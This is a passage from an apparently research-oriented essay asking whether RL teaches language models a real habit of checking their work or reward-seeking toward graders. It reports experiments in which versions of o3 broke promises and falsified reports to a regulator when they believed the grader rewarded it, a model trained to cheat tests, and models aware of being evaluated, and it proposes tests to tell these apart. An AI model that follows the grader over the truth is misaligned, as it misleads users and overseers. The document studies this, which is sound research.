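| Another model's answers | CTRL's critic with GPT-4o | Yes | Weak to moderate. Better than an untrained critic on two tests, worse on one |
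| Other checkable subjects | *Critique-Coder* on logic | No | Moderate for first answers, with equal training data. No evidence of better correction |
| Open-ended answers, criticised by another model | CriticGPT on answers rated flawless | Yes | Suggestive. It found real faults, but there was no untrained critic for comparison |
| Open-ended answers, written by the trained model | Yin and colleagues | No | Strong for the asymmetry in first answers. Correction not measured |
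| Questions that should not get an answer | Kirichenko and colleagues, Tsvilodub and colleagues | Sometimes | Fairly strong that reasoning training does not bring abstention with it. Moderate that it does harm |
| Everyday work and factual claims | Anthropic's tests of its own models | Mostly no | Observation only. No link to a training method |

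## Whether the model has a habit of checking or a way of earning reward

Results on new tasks show how well trained correction generalizes, but not why a model checks its work. Suppose a model rereads its solutions to mathematics problems and fixes the mistakes. It may have a skill, meaning it can find and fix errors when prompted. It may have a habit, meaning it checks without being prompted, even in subjects unlike its training problems. Or it may have a goal of being right, in which case it keeps checking and reports what it finds even when doing so earns no reward.

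Virtue epistemologists study what makes someone a good inquirer. Some, such as Linda Zagzebski and Jason Baehr, similarly distinguish a reliable ability, such as a good memory, from a character trait, such as intellectual carefulness, that includes the motive to use it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" for internal features that help to cause a model's behaviour and stay partly the same across settings. In this sense, a language model can have a motive without a felt desire.

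A model could do the same checking because it expects a grader to reward it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model represents its grader internally and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor in everyday use. The model may pursue reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* argues that nobody can currently tell these two motives apart in a real model.

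### What the rewards leave open

The argument for doubting that training produces more than a way of earning reward has two premises and a conclusion:

1. RL makes more likely whatever led to reward.
2. In training, the true answer and the answer that the grader accepts are nearly always the same.
3. So the rewards alone do not settle whether a model learns to follow the truth or the grader.

The first premise follows from how the training works. In GRPO, the advantage of an output depends only on its reward and the rewards of the other outputs in its group. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) makes the same point in a formal model of selection, where the reward frequency is how often each action earns reward in each situation and includes no information about who judged the action or by what criteria. Two models that write the same answers for different reasons therefore get the same rewards.

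The second premise holds best for mathematics with reliable reference answers, but even there the grader marks a few answers wrongly. Suppose 1% of the reference answers are wrong. A model that always gives the true answer earns an average reward of 0.99, while a model that always predicts the reference answer earns 1. On a problem with a wrong reference answer, if 15 of 16 sampled answers are true and one matches the reference, GRPO gives the matching answer an advantage of about +3.87 and each true answer about −0.26. The rewards are therefore not quite neutral, because they favour the reference answer wherever it differs from the true one.

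Disagreements between reward and correctness matter more when the model can predict them. It can hardly predict a random typing error in an answer key, but it can much more easily learn that a trained grader scores confident planning or long lists too highly.

Good scores don't prove that a model has a goal of being right, but it may still have one, because its goals could depend on more than the rewards. Pretraining text contains many examples of people who care whether a claim is true, so a model may start RL with some tendency to care about this too. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a simple mathematical model to illustrate how the starting point affects what RL strengthens, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

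In a well-known video game example, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Højmark and colleagues credit the example to 2022 papers by Langosco, Shah and others. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent acts competently but pursues the wrong goal.

In the game, one can move the coin during training and so reward only the agents that look for it. Training cannot reward only the models that look for the truth in the same way, because the grader determines the reward. When the grader's answer differs from the truth, the model is rewarded for giving the grader's answer. Højmark and colleagues argue for this reason that a wider range of training problems may not remove reward-seeking, since a model that correctly predicts the grader scores well on the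 new problems too. The two motives can be distinguished only in a test outside training.

### Rewarded behaviour without a desire for reward

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* objects to an inference that people often add to this argument, that a model rewarded for checking therefore wants reward. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of a robot that collects trash. Reward might strengthen a rule inside the robot that makes no mention of reward, such as "if there is trash in the middle of the visual field, grab it".

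A model could acquire a habit of checking in the same way. RL might strengthen a rule such as "if the question asks for a length and the answer is negative, recalculate". The rule mentions neither truth nor the grader. Højmark and colleagues accept this and do not count a model as reward-seeking just because it earns a lot of reward.

Turner's objection therefore weakens the case for reward-seeking, but it doesn't support the idea that the model has a goal of being right. A large collection of separate rules, each with its own trigger, would be a skill, or at most a habit in the subjects where RL built it. The objection also adds a second narrow explanation of the evidence. Separate rules should fail on tasks where their triggers don't occur, while reward-seeking should carry over to any task with a grader the model can predict.

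Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on the current episode, and argues that some similar motives are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. An experiment that rules out one of these motives does not rule out the others.

### What happened when o3's beliefs about the grader changed

If a model follows its grader, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this on saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

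Telling a model in its prompt what the grader rewards can sometimes reveal whether the model is seeking reward. In an example from the shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test, and some models then chose whatever they thought the testers were looking for.

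Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the beliefs through further training. They fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described what different parties prefer. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers one style of Python code, such as double quotation marks, and that another party prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The result is the difference between the two copies:

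grader gap = rate(grader wants f, other party wants the opposite) − rate(grader wants the opposite, other party wants f)

Each rate is the share of programs with the feature f. The two parties' wishes must conflict. In early trials that described only one party's wishes, models assumed that the party they were trying to please would agree, so the results did not show which party they were following.

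Højmark and colleagues repeated this for three style choices, four versions of o3 and 14 programming evaluations. The gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late versions, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, the gap changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that later versions were simply more obedient to whatever they had read. They also judged that the increase was not explained by later versions absorbing the documents better, or recalling them more often because they reasoned for longer.

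Another experiment used honesty instead of quotation marks, which are a matter of taste. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a programming task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other had learned the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
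|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise at a rate close to 87% even before it read the documents. It became honest after learning from them that the grader rewards honesty, although the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred the finished task. The model apparently changed its behaviour because it expected honesty to score well. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, also produced a small gap for the early version and a large one for the late version.

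To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three evaluations, it was wrong about the copy trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to that copy's training, since the original model already favoured the grader. They also tested a version of the model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Its average grader gap on one style choice was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

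This is the strongest evidence that RL can teach a model to follow its grader, but none of the experiments put the grader in conflict with the correct answer to a factual or mathematical problem. A model might break a promise for reward but still not give a wrong answer to a sum. The experiments also used intermediate versions of o3, and nearly all the tasks involved code.

Not every run produces the effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment during a training course and did not find the effect. The attempt used Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL with verifiable rewards. The two runs differ in many ways, and one failed replication can't show which difference mattered, but it is evidence that verifiable rewards don't automatically produce reward-seeking.

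Anthropic's findings, which Højmark and colleagues summarise, suggest that o3 is not a special case. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning had mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, shifting the activations away from a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Some of that reward evidently depended on the representation, though the model did not necessarily earn it by giving false answers.

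### What varied training favours

The best argument that a model learns a real habit of checking is based on the variety of its training tasks. It could learn separate tricks for algebra, programming, chemistry and logic, but recalculating a result or testing it against the conditions of the problem helps in all of them. Over enough tasks, real checking may be the simplest strategy that earns reward. Reasoning about the grader often can't replace this work. Even if a model correctly predicts that a program will compare its final number with a reference answer, it still has to find the number.

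*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to examine the competition between attempts at a task that include reasoning about reward and attempts that do not. RL increases the share of whichever kind succeeds more often. The outcome depends on which kind is more successful at the start, how fast each improves with practice, and how well practice on one task carries over to others.

As a simplified example, suppose that 1% of attempts reason about reward and succeed 60% of the time, while the rest take the direct approach and succeed 40% of the time. Each round of training multiplies each kind's share by its success rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. The odds of reward-seeking then grow by half every round, and it becomes the majority after 12 rounds. But if the direct approach reaches the same success rate after five rounds, reward-seeking stops growing at about 7% of attempts.

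More varied training favors general strategies over tricks that work on only one task, because general strategies get practice on every task. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still become dominant if training covers enough different environments. This assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as direct skill does.

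Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during RL. Most discussion of these pressures has relied on qualitative arguments, and measurements would let researchers compare and test those arguments.

Strategies other than reward-seeking could also carry over from one task to another. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably carries over very well and has nothing to do with seeking reward, and the same could be said of rereading one's work. The toy model cannot be used to predict whether checking or reward-seeking would prevail, because it sorts attempts into only two kinds and puts a general habit of checking in the same group as a trick that works on a single problem.

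Whether a model learns to check its work or to seek reward probably depends on the graders. If they are accurate and hard to predict without solving the problem, reasoning about them adds little and checking has the advantage. If they share predictable faults, or the environment reveals what they test for, a model that reasons about them can earn reward that honest checking would miss. Programming environments often give such clues, which is one reason Højmark and colleagues looked for reward-seeking there. Adding subjects with worse graders, such as essays and advice, to correction training may therefore spread reward-seeking instead of checking.

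Another option is to reward a broad disposition directly. OpenAI used RL on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits, and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas outside the training. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) report in *Beneficial Trait RL* that the traits included truthfulness and openness about the model's own thinking. They reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B after only 100 training steps, but got much weaker results with two other models. They suspect that their artificial training data were not good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve.

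These results are stronger evidence of a broad habit than the studies of correction alone. They are weaker evidence about why the model behaves this way, because a model that had learned what graders of beneficial behaviour score highly would also do well on most of these benchmarks.

### Tests that would separate the readings

A model with a habit of checking should behave the same as one that has learned a way of earning reward on an ordinary benchmark, where the prompt includes an instruction to check and a grader rewards the result. The two should behave differently when one of these conditions changes.

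| Change | Skill only | Habit | Goal of being right | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to check | Rarely checks | Checks | Checks | Checks if it expects credit |
| No grader | Checks when asked | Checks | Checks | Checks less |
| Checking has a cost | Checks when asked | Checks as before, whatever the cost | Checks more when an error would matter more | Checks only if the expected reward exceeds the cost |
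| Grader believed to prefer a falsehood | Reports what a requested check finds | Reports what the check finds | States the truth | States the falsehood |
| Further training that does not reward checking | Still able to check when asked | Checks less and less | Keeps checking longest | Stops once it learns that checking doesn't pay |

Real models may well be a mixture of the two. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, so a model could have a habit of checking in mathematics but do what the grader rewards in programming.

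Researchers have partly tested whether models check their work without being told to. Reasoning models recheck mathematics unprompted, although most of these checks change nothing. When a question lacks necessary information, they often notice the gap but answer anyway, and Anthropic saw Mythos 5 skip checks in real work that would have taken almost no effort. These results fit a habit limited to certain subjects better than a general one. They don't show why models check in those subjects, because a reward-seeking model would also have learned that careful mathematics earns reward.

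Removing the grader is hard to do convincingly, because the model may still believe its work is being scored. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two versions of an open model that differ only in about three more weeks of RL. The later version remarked roughly twice as often that it might be in a test. OpenAI reports that by the end of one capabilities-focused run, the model's reasoning about oversight had become so elaborate that it was sometimes hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training. Even without a grader, a model might also work out what a good one would reward, and then behave just as a truthful model would. A sharp drop in checking would therefore be evidence of reward-seeking, but steady checking would be only weak evidence against it. A better test would be to train one copy of the model on documents saying that a certain kind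 of work is always scored, train another on documents saying that it is never scored, and compare how often each corrects its own errors.

An easier test is to deduct reward for checking. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a first answer is wrong 10% of the time, and a check fixes half of the wrong answers and breaks no right ones. Checking then raises the expected reward by 0.05, so a reward-seeking model should skip it if the deduction is 0.08. A model that aims to be right should sometimes check anyway, and should do so more readily when the user says that an error would do harm, even if the reward stays the same. The deduction has to be stated in the instructions, without any training on it. Tsvilodub and colleagues penalized unnecessary reasoning during training, which taught the model a new way of working and did not reveal what it already valued. The main studies of SCoRe, PAG and DeepSeek's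 proof generator report no test of this kind.

The test with a grader that prefers a falsehood would be the most direct, and the o3 experiments came close to it. The late version's willingness to falsify reports depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded. A test of self-correction would need documents saying that the answer key for some type of problem contains a known mistake. One copy of the model would learn that graders still use the faulty key, and another that they have stopped. Researchers would then measure how often each copy finds the true answer in its reasoning but submits the false one. The documents would have to say plainly that the key is wrong. Otherwise the model might come to believe the mistake, much as models in the early trials assumed that different parties agreed. In an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a member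 of the research team said that the method should also work for other dispositions, such as telling users what they want to hear, but that the team had not explored this much.

There is encouraging evidence that broad traits persist, but little evidence about whether checking does. OpenAI found that the beneficial traits it studied held up under adversarial pressure, and Samyani and Jozdien found the same for GPT-OSS-20B when prompts pushed it to adopt a harmful persona. However, prompts don't change the model's weights, so they are a milder test than further training. To test whether checking persists, one could train a model to correct itself in mathematics, continue with RL on tasks where quick, unchecked answers earn just as much reward, and measure the fix rate and break rate at intervals without asking it to revise.

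How the checking disappears would matter as much as whether it disappears. If checking is a habit, it should weaken gradually and need practice to return. If the model was checking only to earn reward, a few documents saying that graders reward checking again might be enough to bring it back.
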